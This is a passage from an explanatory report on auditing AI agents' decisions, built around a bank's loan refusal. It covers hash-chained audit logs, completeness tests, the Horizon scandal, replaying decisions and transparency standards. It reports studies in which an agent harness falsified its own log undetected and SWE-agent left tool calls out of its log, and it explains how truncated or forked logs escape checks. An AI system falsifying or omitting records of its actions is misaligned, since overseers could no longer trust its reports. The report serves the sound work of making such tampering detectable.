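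A forger who changes the score can also recompute every later hash, which gives 63, 47 and 15. The new chain is valid because computing a hash requires no secret. It is even easier to delete the last entry, the clerk's signature, which leaves a valid chain of four entries ending in 54. The auditor can only detect either change by knowing that the last hash used to be 36, and has to learn this from someone outside the bank's control. For example, the bank could print the last hash on the refusal letter so that the applicant has a copy.

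This method cannot detect an event that the agent never logged. If the agent retrieved two credit files but logged only one, the chain would still end in 36, which would match the number on the letter.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) attacked a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain chain detected edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. They closed that gap by also sealing the entries in batches with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of a batch into a single value. They could detect a fork, in which an operator shows different readers different versions of the log, only after publishing a hash for each batch on a public blockchain. A regulator or timestamping service could hold the hashes instead if both sides trusted it. Either way, entries written since the last publication remain exposed.

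An auditor can't detect truncation in a plain hash chain without an outside copy of the last hash, though designers sometimes expect the chain alone to be enough. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write that an auditor can recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Their prototype keeps a plain chain with no outside copy of the last hash, so recomputing the hashes can't rule out truncation.

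A hash chain also protects false entries just as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a harness, the program that runs an agent's model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They then made the harness falsify its own log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

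### Audit trails and receipts in practice

The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues records approvals, waivers and other human decisions in the same chain as technical events, with the name of the person responsible and the reasons. The European draft's definition of traceability lacks this feature. In their example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators could use the trail to find out which version was running and who had approved it without searching through emails. In the loan case, the trail would include the bank's approval of the scoring tool's update. The design still depends on people entering their decisions.

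A log can also lose entries by accident. Programs often answer before saving the record, and a crash in between loses it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) addresses this with a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt identifies the request and the record, and shows whether the record had reached permanent storage. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record. Shaw tested a stricter rule, under which the system gives no decision until it has saved the entry.

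| Design | What it does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Seals entries in a chain and in batches, and publishes a hash per batch | About 48 microseconds per entry, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes, against 272; a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries for publication |
| Beshane, without waiting for storage | Signs a receipt marked "not durable" | 142 microseconds; about 27,200 requests a second |
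| Beshane, waiting for storage | Signs a receipt once the record is saved | 16 milliseconds; about 242 requests a second |
| Shaw | Saves each decision before answering | A median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation, with 99% answered within half a second |
| Nian and colleagues | Checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record | A median of 8.3 milliseconds |
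| Ojewale and colleagues | Chains technical events and human decisions | None reported |

These are prototypes, and several were measured on a single computer, so the figures are weak evidence of which design is fastest. They do suggest that processing time is a poor reason for lenders not to keep such logs. At Shaw's rate, and with ten saved decisions per application, a bank could process about 21,000 applications an hour. Waiting 16 milliseconds for a receipt would matter to a high-speed trader, but hardly to a loan applicant who expects an answer by post.

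### Finding the missing entries

The simplest test of completeness is to perform known actions and count how many appear in the log. An auditor could submit 300 test applications, each with its own reference number, keep a separate list of what the agent did with them, and check the log for every action. Nian and colleagues define the Action Coverage Rate as the share of relevant actions that appear. They pair it with Record Fidelity, the share of required fields recoverable for each recorded action, because an entry containing only "database called" would count towards coverage but be of little use.

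Suppose all 300 applications appear in the log. If the true loss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no loss in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system loses at most about 1% of applications, provided that it handles tests and real applications alike. With only 20 applications, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 14%.

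To check that the log is complete, the auditor also needs to draw the sample from another source, such as copies of the refusal letters. If they pick twenty refusals from the log, all twenty will have entries, so they won't find any that went unrecorded. Checking in the opposite direction, from the log to the letters, tests whether the recorded refusals happened.

Entries are most likely to disappear when something breaks, so testing a log under normal conditions proves little. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, into a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, a checker outside the system compared the answers that clients had received with the chain and found none missing. Shaw then weakened the database so that it confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Seven decisions vanished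 over five runs, and every chain still verified. This control showed that the checker could detect a loss.

Shaw's chain also contained 287 decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An entry proves that the system reached a decision, but someone still has to check whether anyone acted on it.

Tests with known actions cover only the routes that the auditor knows about, and a provider could design a system to recognise them. To check logs of real work, the auditor needs a second record that the audited system didn't write. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and its model, and recorded the processes that the harness started. They compared these records with the harness's own log in both directions. In their strictest trial, with the rules fixed beforehand, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms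 on 84 unaltered logs. The comparison also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers looked for a similar independent record in sixteen agent frameworks and found none.

Zhao infers from this that a log can contradict a claim more easily than it can support one. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm. One genuine email without an approval contradicts the claim, if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the log, which signatures on the log can't provide. In Zhao's constructed case, the log's signature is valid and the log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account,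 so the right verdict on it is "undecidable".

Two incomplete logs can be used to estimate how many actions both missed, with the same method biologists use to count animals. If one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both, the estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720, or 1,000. Together the logs hold 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried a version of this on a test system whose logging components he repeatedly killed and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. However, he excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, just below his 90% target.

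The estimate's accuracy depends on how the losses arise. In simulations where the logs lost more of the actions that the remaining record didn't capture, the interval contained the true count as little as 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated the failure. A bank whose logs share a server would have a similar problem, because one crash would remove the same actions from both logs and make the estimated total too low. An auditor could use the method to decide where to look, but shouldn't pass a system based on its result.

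### Horizon

For years the British Post Office prosecuted people based on computer records that would have done badly on all of these tests. The records came from Horizon, which did not involve AI. The High Court described it as an electronic point-of-sale and accounting system that the Post Office introduced in all its branches in about 1999 or 2000. Subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters were poorly placed to find that evidence.

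A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This was a civil case about the system's reliability and did not overturn any convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

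Answerability failed first. To prove theft, the Post Office had to show that the subpostmaster had taken money. A shortfall shows only that Horizon's balance was higher than the cash in the branch, and a bug that counted a deposit twice could produce the same figure as a theft. In Janssen's terms, the record did not link the shortfall to anything the subpostmaster did. The Post Office supplied that link by assuming that the software was right.

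Fujitsu's ability to make remote changes undermined the log's integrity. If each branch had received the last hash of a chained log every evening, it could have detected later edits to old entries. But the chain would have remained valid if Fujitsu had added a correction as a new entry, so the log would also have needed a reliable record of who wrote each entry. Even then, the hashes would not have revealed wrong figures that a bug had entered in the log.

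To test whether Horizon's log was complete, an investigator would have needed records that Horizon hadn't produced, such as customers' receipts or banks' records of transactions made through the branch. Comparing these with the log might have revealed a missing or duplicated transaction. A subpostmaster could rarely have done this alone, which is a reason to put the burden on whoever relies on the log.

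### The loan log as evidence

To check whether the bank followed its lending policy when it refused the loan, the auditor needs both the score and the cut-off in force that day, so a log that records a score of 41 but no cut-off isn't enough. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a fraud detector scores a payment at 0.72 and lets it through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators need the score, the threshold and the reasons for setting it there.

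The log could show whether the clerk was able to intervene, but only if it records her authority to reject the agent's proposal and how long she had before the letter went out.

It is harder to establish from the log whether the credit file was the applicant's. The log can link the file's number to her application, and a copy of the contents would show which debts it listed. But if the credit agency had put another person's debts in her file, every entry at the bank could be accurate and the answer would still be wrong. Only the agency or the original lenders have records linking each debt to the person who owes it.

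Printing the last hash on her letter would stop the bank from secretly rewriting the entries that the hash covers, but the bank could still delete them once the retention period ended. She would then have proof that a log had existed but no entries to read.

To check that the log is complete, the auditor could start from the letters and look for each refusal in the log. The auditor could also compare the log with any records kept by outside companies. The company that runs the language model might have kept a copy of each call. One provider had done so, and when Dai and colleagues compared 708 calls with their ledger, every one was identical. The credit agency probably records each request for a file. If it has two requests for this application and the agent's log has one, the log is missing an entry, though the auditor would have to replay the decision to find out whether the second file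 changed the score.

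## Reconstructing and replaying a single decision

Suppose the agent retrieved two credit files before it proposed refusing the loan, and one belonged to a stranger. The auditor could try to do three things with the record. The easiest is to put the steps in order, from the first retrieval to the clerk's signature. The second is to replay the decision by running it again, either unchanged or with one step altered. The third is to find the cause by establishing whether the bank would still have refused the loan without the stranger's file.

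To find out what caused the refusal, the auditor has to change something, run the rest again and compare the results. The order of the steps isn't enough to identify the cause, because everything the agent did came before the refusal, including steps that made no difference to it. A replay that only reproduces the refusal isn't enough either. Making the change and rerunning the rest takes a much more detailed record than the AI Act requires.

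### Four levels and twelve requirements

Mahale's draft specification of September 2026 sets out the requirements for such a record in four cumulative levels. L0 is the technical documentation and logs that a provider would file under the AI Act, in whatever detail the provider chooses. At L1, an auditor can recover the steps of one decision in order. At L2, the auditor can investigate which step caused the outcome by changing one step and rerunning the decision with the rest of its randomness held fixed. At L3, the answer should also hold up when someone disputes it.

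| Purpose | Requirement | What the provider must record or arrange | Cost, according to Mahale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the steps in order (L1) | R1 | An identifier for the decision, a number for each step, and the earlier step whose output it used | Low |
| | R2 | The type of each step, such as model call, tool call or retrieval | Low |
| | R3 | The inputs and outputs of each step, or hashes of them with the content still retrievable | Grows with volume |
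| | R4 | The rule that produces the final decision, which must not itself call a model | Low |
| Rerun them with a change (L2) | R5 | A key for each random choice, which depends only on the decision, the step and the number of the replay | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| | R6 | The probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs | The highest of the twelve |
| | R7 | The versions of the model, software and hardware | Low |
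| | R8 | Whether it is safe to run each tool again | Low |
| | R9 | The outside data that each tool read, and when | Grows with volume |
| Withstand a challenge (L3) | R10 | Storage of the record for as long as the technical documentation | A matter of policy |
| | R11 | One party responsible for the whole record, or a shared key that joins the parts | Needs agreement between companies |
| | R12 | The direction of each effect, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Low |

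Half of the requirements add little burden because they change what the provider records, not how much. R5 is worth adopting early because it can't be applied to past decisions. Programs usually take random numbers from a running sequence, so the number a step gets depends on how many the program has already used. If a replay adds or skips one step, every later step gets a different number. Generating each number from a key tied to its step avoids this, but nobody can work out the keys afterwards for a decision the agent made without them.

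R6 requires a lot of storage because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 500-token answer would take about 100 megabytes. A summary of them could be much smaller.

Some evidence suggests that the links in R1 matter as much as the files in R3. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with 44 recorded runs of AI agents that develop trading strategies. The auditor, a language model with a limited number of lookups, could replay all 44 decisions when the files were organised by stage and linked, but none from the same files without that organisation. A patient person might have managed better with the unorganised files.

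### Why a second run differs

The simplest way to repeat a run exactly is to reuse the model's recorded responses instead of calling it again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every response from the model and the tools. In a replay, the program around the model runs again and gets the stored response whenever its request matches a stored one. This works however unpredictable the model is. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the code and configuration must stay the same, the program must behave identically given identical inputs, and the log must include every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.

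Such playback can confirm that the log is detailed enough to rebuild the decision, but it can't show how the model would have responded to one credit file instead of two. The log has no response to a request the model never received. Finding out requires calling the model again, and its answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the file.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of tokens. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a Qwen model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,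 New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions, and a tiny discrepancy can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks. Each later token is then based on a text that includes the different token.

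The order of the additions changes because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The software on the chip splits up the sums according to the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. An identical batch gives an identical result, so the hardware isn't behaving randomly. For the bank, though, the facts the model lists about an applicant could depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

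Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Other studies have measured larger slowdowns. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that routines of this kind cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Their alternative, which keeps the fast routines but pads batches to a fixed size, produced 15% to 324% more text than the slow routines. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output slowed a whole batch of eleven by 56%, and suggests that this may be why providers largely confine the method to debugging and verification.

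The bank would need to use the repeatable routines for every application from the start, including the thousands that nobody will dispute. If the original run used the standard routines, a later run on the repeatable ones will match other repeatable runs but not necessarily the original. Doubling a calculation time of seconds would hardly matter to a lender, but if another company hosts the model, that company decides which routines to use. Even with the repeatable routines, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, which is why R7 requires the versions of both.

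Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, compared a hosted model with one on their own server by repeating identical requests with the same seed, the number that starts a random sequence. Their server reproduced all 34 calls, and the hosted model reproduced none of four. Four calls is a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed.

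The rest of the agent can also prevent an exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task, with no language model involved, at 24 points and restored five copies of each. Tools in the simulation failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher. The saved state didn't include how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so every copy resumed from the same wrong place in that sequence. Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points. An auditor should therefore compare replays with the original run, not only with one another.

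### What counts as the same decision

In that simulation, the task's final result was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would have missed all the differences between runs. Whether such differences matter depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents several times on invented financial cases and compared both their decisions and the tools they called. One agent gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

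Some of that variation is harmless, such as two independent lookups in a different order. But in one case, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs and called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. Another agent sometimes called the same tools in the same order in every run but made different decisions. An audit criterion for replay has to specify whether it compares decisions, tools, tool inputs or tool results.

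The standard also has to set the number of runs, because a provider could otherwise improve its score by running fewer. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

The auditor must also decide how to handle outside data. If the agent contacts the credit agency again, the file may have changed since the refusal, so a different result could come from the new file instead of the agent. Supplying the stored file avoids this, but the auditor needs a rule for when the agent requests something it didn't request the first time.

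### Which step made the difference

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for causes by experiment. The method goes back to one step, lets the model choose again there, runs the rest of the decision forward many times and measures how far the outcomes shift. The trouble is that every later step chooses again too. Mahale uses a chain of four invented steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1, to show how misleading this can be:

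- Step 1 picks 0 or 1 at random and affects nothing.
- Step 2, a retrieval, also picks at random, and it is the decisive step.
- Step 3 picks at random and affects nothing.
- Step 4, a tool call, copies the retrieval nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time.

The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run, both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

Suppose the auditor redraws step 1 and then every later step. The retrieval now has a 50% chance of going either way, and the tool call copies it, so the outcome averages 0.5. The auditor therefore measures an effect of −0.50 for step 1, although step 1 does nothing. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50, for the same reason. More repetitions won't separate the two steps, because the true values are equal.

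The alternative is to hold the original randomness fixed. Each later step gets the same random number as in the recorded run, so its output changes only if its input does. Redrawing step 1 then has no effect. When the auditor redraws the retrieval, it returns 1 again half the time, and the outcome stays at 1. The other half of the time it returns 0, the tool call copies the 0, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, down from 1 in the recorded run, so the effect is −0.50.

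| Step | Effect if later steps choose again | Effect with the original randomness fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The second method separates the irrelevant steps from the others in this run, but it fails in about one run in ten, when the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval gave 1 and the tool call gave 0, for an outcome of 0.5. If the retrieval is changed to 0 and the randomness is held fixed, the tool call still does the opposite and gives 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the method gives the retrieval a score of exactly 0 even though it was the decisive step.

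The retrieval does matter in such a run. If the auditor freezes the tool call at 0 and redraws only the retrieval, the outcome falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.25. The retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call, and here these two effects cancel.

They cancel exactly only because Mahale gave both steps equal weight. If the retrieval counted for 60% of the outcome and the tool call for 40%, the effect in a reversed run would be −0.10, a fifth of its usual size. Real systems would probably produce few exact zeros, but the method could still understate how much a step mattered.

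A step also scores zero if its output never changes when the auditor redraws it. The bank's scoring tool may always return the same score for the same facts, so redrawing it can't show how much the refusal depended on the score. Mahale therefore wants every zero reported with the rate at which the step's output changed. If that rate is also zero, the auditor has to force a different output to find out whether the step affected the decision.

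An auditor can conclude from a score of 0 only that redrawing this step in this run didn't change the average outcome, not that the step was irrelevant. A nonzero score is more informative, because an irrelevant step always scores exactly 0 when the replay is exact and the randomness stays fixed. If unaltered replays vary, the auditor should disregard any effect smaller than that variation.

Holding randomness fixed is much harder in a language model than in a chain of zeros and ones. Changing one step alters the text that later steps receive, which alters the probabilities of the next token, so the same random number may pick a different token. Mahale simulated two sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. With the probabilities stored under R6, the best method picked the same token from both sets 82% of the time. Reusing only the random number produced a match 63% of the time with 32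 possible tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. If real models behave like the simulation, dropping R6 could undo most of the benefit of R5, although Mahale says it would only widen the margin of error.

Shah handles the redrawing of later steps with a different rule, which attributes the outcome to the latest step where choosing again still changes it. When Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain, it picked the tool call every time. Mahale's own measure, which keeps the randomness fixed, showed the largest effect at the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled and Mahale's measure finds the step whose own choice made the difference. For the loan, Shah's rule might pick the model's list of facts and Mahale's measure the retrieval of the stranger's file, so the auditor has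 to say which one the finding is about.

Some outcomes happen only when two errors occur together. If the bank refused the loan only because the agent fetched the wrong file and the model overlooked the name on it, testing one step at a time would make each error look fully responsible. Shah divides responsibility between the errors by testing the steps in many combinations. In a constructed example with two equally necessary errors, this method gave the errors responsibility scores of 0.44 and 0.45.

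### Reading the trace instead of rerunning it

Because replay is laborious, many researchers have instead asked a language model to read the trace, the log of a single run, and name the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures, each labelled with the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total writing the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%.

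Newer models do better on the benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter traces, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so current figures may be higher.

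A high score can also be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose builders inserted one error into each run. On one set of 311 runs, three commercial models found the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time. A simple word-counting program found it every time. The program looked at each step without comparing it to earlier ones, so it must have picked up traces of how the builders inserted the errors. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when they added ordinary reasoning after the error.

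Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time in their collection of runs, but did little better than chance on failures where replay had confirmed a decisive step.

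Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished trace can't show whether something caused an agent's behaviour or merely occurred alongside it. They want any causal claim about an agent's behaviour to rest on a rerun with the suspected cause changed, or on a method validated against such reruns. The claim should also come with a measured rate at which unaltered replays match the original. Several existing methods rerun the agent, but none that they reviewed reported that rate. They acknowledge that their own two experiments don't meet the standard either.

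This seems the right standard for an audit finding. The auditor could still use a model's reading of the trace to choose which steps to replay first. The benchmark figures may overstate how well models would do even at that, because every run in Who&When ended in a known failure, while the bank's auditor doesn't know at the start whether the refusal was wrong.

### What nobody has tried

No provider has attempted to meet Mahale's specification, and the costs in it are estimates. Mahale checked the calculations only on small invented chains. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools, which can't send a letter or move money when someone reruns them.

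Mahale also planned an experiment to test whether ordinary logs direct people to the right step. Monitoring tools tend to highlight the steps that took longest, produced the most text or came last. Mahale would have ranked the steps of real decisions in these ways and compared the rankings with the effects measured by replay. Mahale predicted that the two would match poorly, and that some decisive steps would look negligible in the log. There is no result because Mahale didn't have access to a working system that makes regulated decisions. Mahale published the full plan, which a bank with such a system could carry out.

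### Replaying the refusal

At L0, the auditor has a diagram of the agent and whatever log entries the software company chose to keep. The entries might show two retrievals but not whose files were retrieved or whether the model used both.

At L1, the auditor can see which files went to the model and which facts it passed to the scoring tool. That may be enough to uphold the complaint. If the stranger's debts are on the list of facts, the bank has made a mistake, whatever its effect on the score. If the software company still has the version of the tool that ran that day, the auditor can also measure part of the effect without calling the language model, by deleting those debts from the list and running the tool again. If the score rises from 41 to 58 and the cut-off was 50, the applicant has a strong case for a new decision.

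This shortcut doesn't show what the model would have listed if it had seen only her file. The auditor needs L2 for that. They could replay the decision 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the stranger's file. Each replay should use the stored copy of her file, because a new request to the credit agency might return a different one or leave another search on her record. If the agent proposes approval in one of the unchanged replays and in 17 of the altered ones, the stranger's file almost certainly caused the refusal. If it proposes approval in nine of the unchanged replays, it was about as likely to approve her as to refuse her, which a log of the original run could not show.

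Even a complete L2 record might not be enough. R7 identifies the model's version, but none of the twelve requirements obliges anyone to keep that version available. If the model's host has withdrawn it, the auditor can only play back the old responses or test a different model. The specification also has no step type for a human decision. A replay could show that the agent would have proposed approval, but not what the clerk would have decided.

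L3 would require the bank, the software company and the model's host to put the same case number on their records, which none of them can arrange alone. It would also require keeping the record, including the contents of the applicant's credit file, for ten years. Mahale recognises that this may conflict with data protection law, but leaves the question open. R12 would matter if a step affected the result in opposite ways. For example, a payslip in the file might raise the applicant's score and also set off a fraud check that lowered it. A report that gave only the size of the payslip's influence would not show both effects.

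## What "transparent" can be taken to require

Transparency concerns who can see what information. A record detailed enough to replay the refusal does not help the applicant if only the bank and its suppliers can see it. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making processes and context of use, but they do not specify who the information should be available to.

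The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines transparency as the property of a system that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Whether information is relevant depends on who receives it and what they need it for. An auditor therefore needs to know the information, the audience and the purpose before testing whether a system is transparent.

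### Information, audience and purpose

Suppose the bank writes a criterion that omits either the information to be disclosed, the audience or the purpose. "We will be transparent to applicants so that they can find errors" doesn't specify any information, so the bank could comply by sending everybody a brochure about credit scoring. "We will disclose the facts behind each refusal so that errors come to light" doesn't specify an audience, so the bank could comply by sending a memo to its own compliance department. "We will tell applicants which facts we used" doesn't specify a purpose, so the bank could comply by writing "your income, debts and payment history", which is true of every applicant but doesn't help them.

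A complete criterion might read: "With each refusal, the bank sends the applicant every fact the language model passed to the scoring tool, along with its amount and source, so that she can find errors." An auditor can sample twenty refusal letters, compare each with the log, and fail any letter that leaves out a debt.

The audience is easy to overlook because a company can become more open to one group and less open to another. A company that sends its regulator extensive documentation but publishes nothing is transparent only to the regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors".

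DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a German specification, breaks the analysis into eight questions: what content, why, with which impact, from whom, to whom, how, when and in which context. The extra questions close some loopholes. For example, if nobody has settled when the bank must send the facts, it could send them after the complaint deadline.

### Lists of items to disclose

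The simplest way to make transparency checkable is to list what somebody must disclose. ISO/IEC 12792 sorts possible items into four levels:

- The context of the system, such as labour practices, consumer needs and environmental effects.
- The system itself, including its intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, and logging and storage.
- The model, including how its developers built it and which other models it depends on.
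- The datasets, including where the data came from and their biases.

The standard defines shared terms, so a bank and a software company mean the same thing by "functional limitations". It describes how items matter to different stakeholders, but its stated aim is to help them identify their needs. Someone must still choose the items for the loan agent and write them into a contract or rule before an auditor can fail anyone for omitting one.

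American health regulators have specified what some software must disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the requirements for federal certification of electronic health record software. In January 2024, it published a rule revising its criterion for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". These cover the tool's developer and funding source, intended patients and purposes, training data, known risks, performance, validation, and plans for maintenance and monitoring.

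This duty is about to end. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described a proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one with the source attributes. ONC's final rule removed only 14 criteria but abolished the attributes. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 review of the rule.

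ONC's reasons for the removal included its findings that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software, govern its use and check its safety. Rare use during care is good evidence about clinicians, but it doesn't show whether a purchasing committee needed the attributes before signing a contract. The list defined the required information much more exactly than its audience or purpose, so ONC and its critics judged its usefulness to different readers. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their own contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

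### What is public about the European draft

Article 13 of the EU AI Act fills in all three places for high-risk systems. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and known risks. The audience is therefore the bank, and the applicant has to rely on Article 86 and other law. What counts as "enough" is still a matter of judgement. The article's duties don't begin for credit scoring until December 2027.

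The draft standard prEN 18229-2 is meant to help with this, but CEN has made little of it public. According to its abstract, it covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for the transparency of AI systems in any sector, primarily for organisations that place them on the market or put them into service. The word "requirements" is encouraging for an auditor, but the abstract doesn't specify how much detail an item would need. If the final text asks only for a statement of known limitations, the software company could meet it by writing "results may vary".

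### Levels for each audience

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades a system from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5. It does this separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* (Lund and Bevara, 2025) combines these separate scales into one that runs from user manuals to full access to training data. This loses the standard's most useful feature, that a system can score well for one audience and badly for another.

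The clerk who signs the agent's proposals is a user. In outline, the levels for users work like this:

| Level | What the user gets | What it could be at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on how the system behaves in typical situations | A manual with sample refusals |
| 2 | Interactive material for practising | A training copy of the agent with invented applicants |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system just did | A "why?" button beside each proposal |
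| 4 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | A form in which the clerk can remove a debt or reduce the loan |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A running commentary with more detail for a new clerk |

Suppose the bank has promised level 4. The auditor reads the manual, logs in to the training copy and presses the button on twenty live proposals. All three work. The auditor then asks what the agent would propose if one of the applicant's debts were gone, and the clerk cannot find out. The agent is at level 3 for users, so it misses the bank's target.

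With the missing level, the clerk could have removed the stranger's debts and watched the proposal change to an approval, and she might have stopped the refusal before the letter went out. The applicant, however, doesn't operate the agent and isn't a user. She comes closest to the general public, so a high level for clerks doesn't show the auditor what she received. Averaging a 4 for users and a 1 for the public would make matters worse, because the result, 2.5, describes neither group.

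These levels mostly measure whether a function exists. A "why?" button that always displayed "this application did not meet our criteria" would arguably earn level 3, since the explanation is brief and immediate. The bank can prevent this by also specifying the content, for example by requiring the button to show the score, the cut-off and the three facts that lowered the score most.

### A score out of 100

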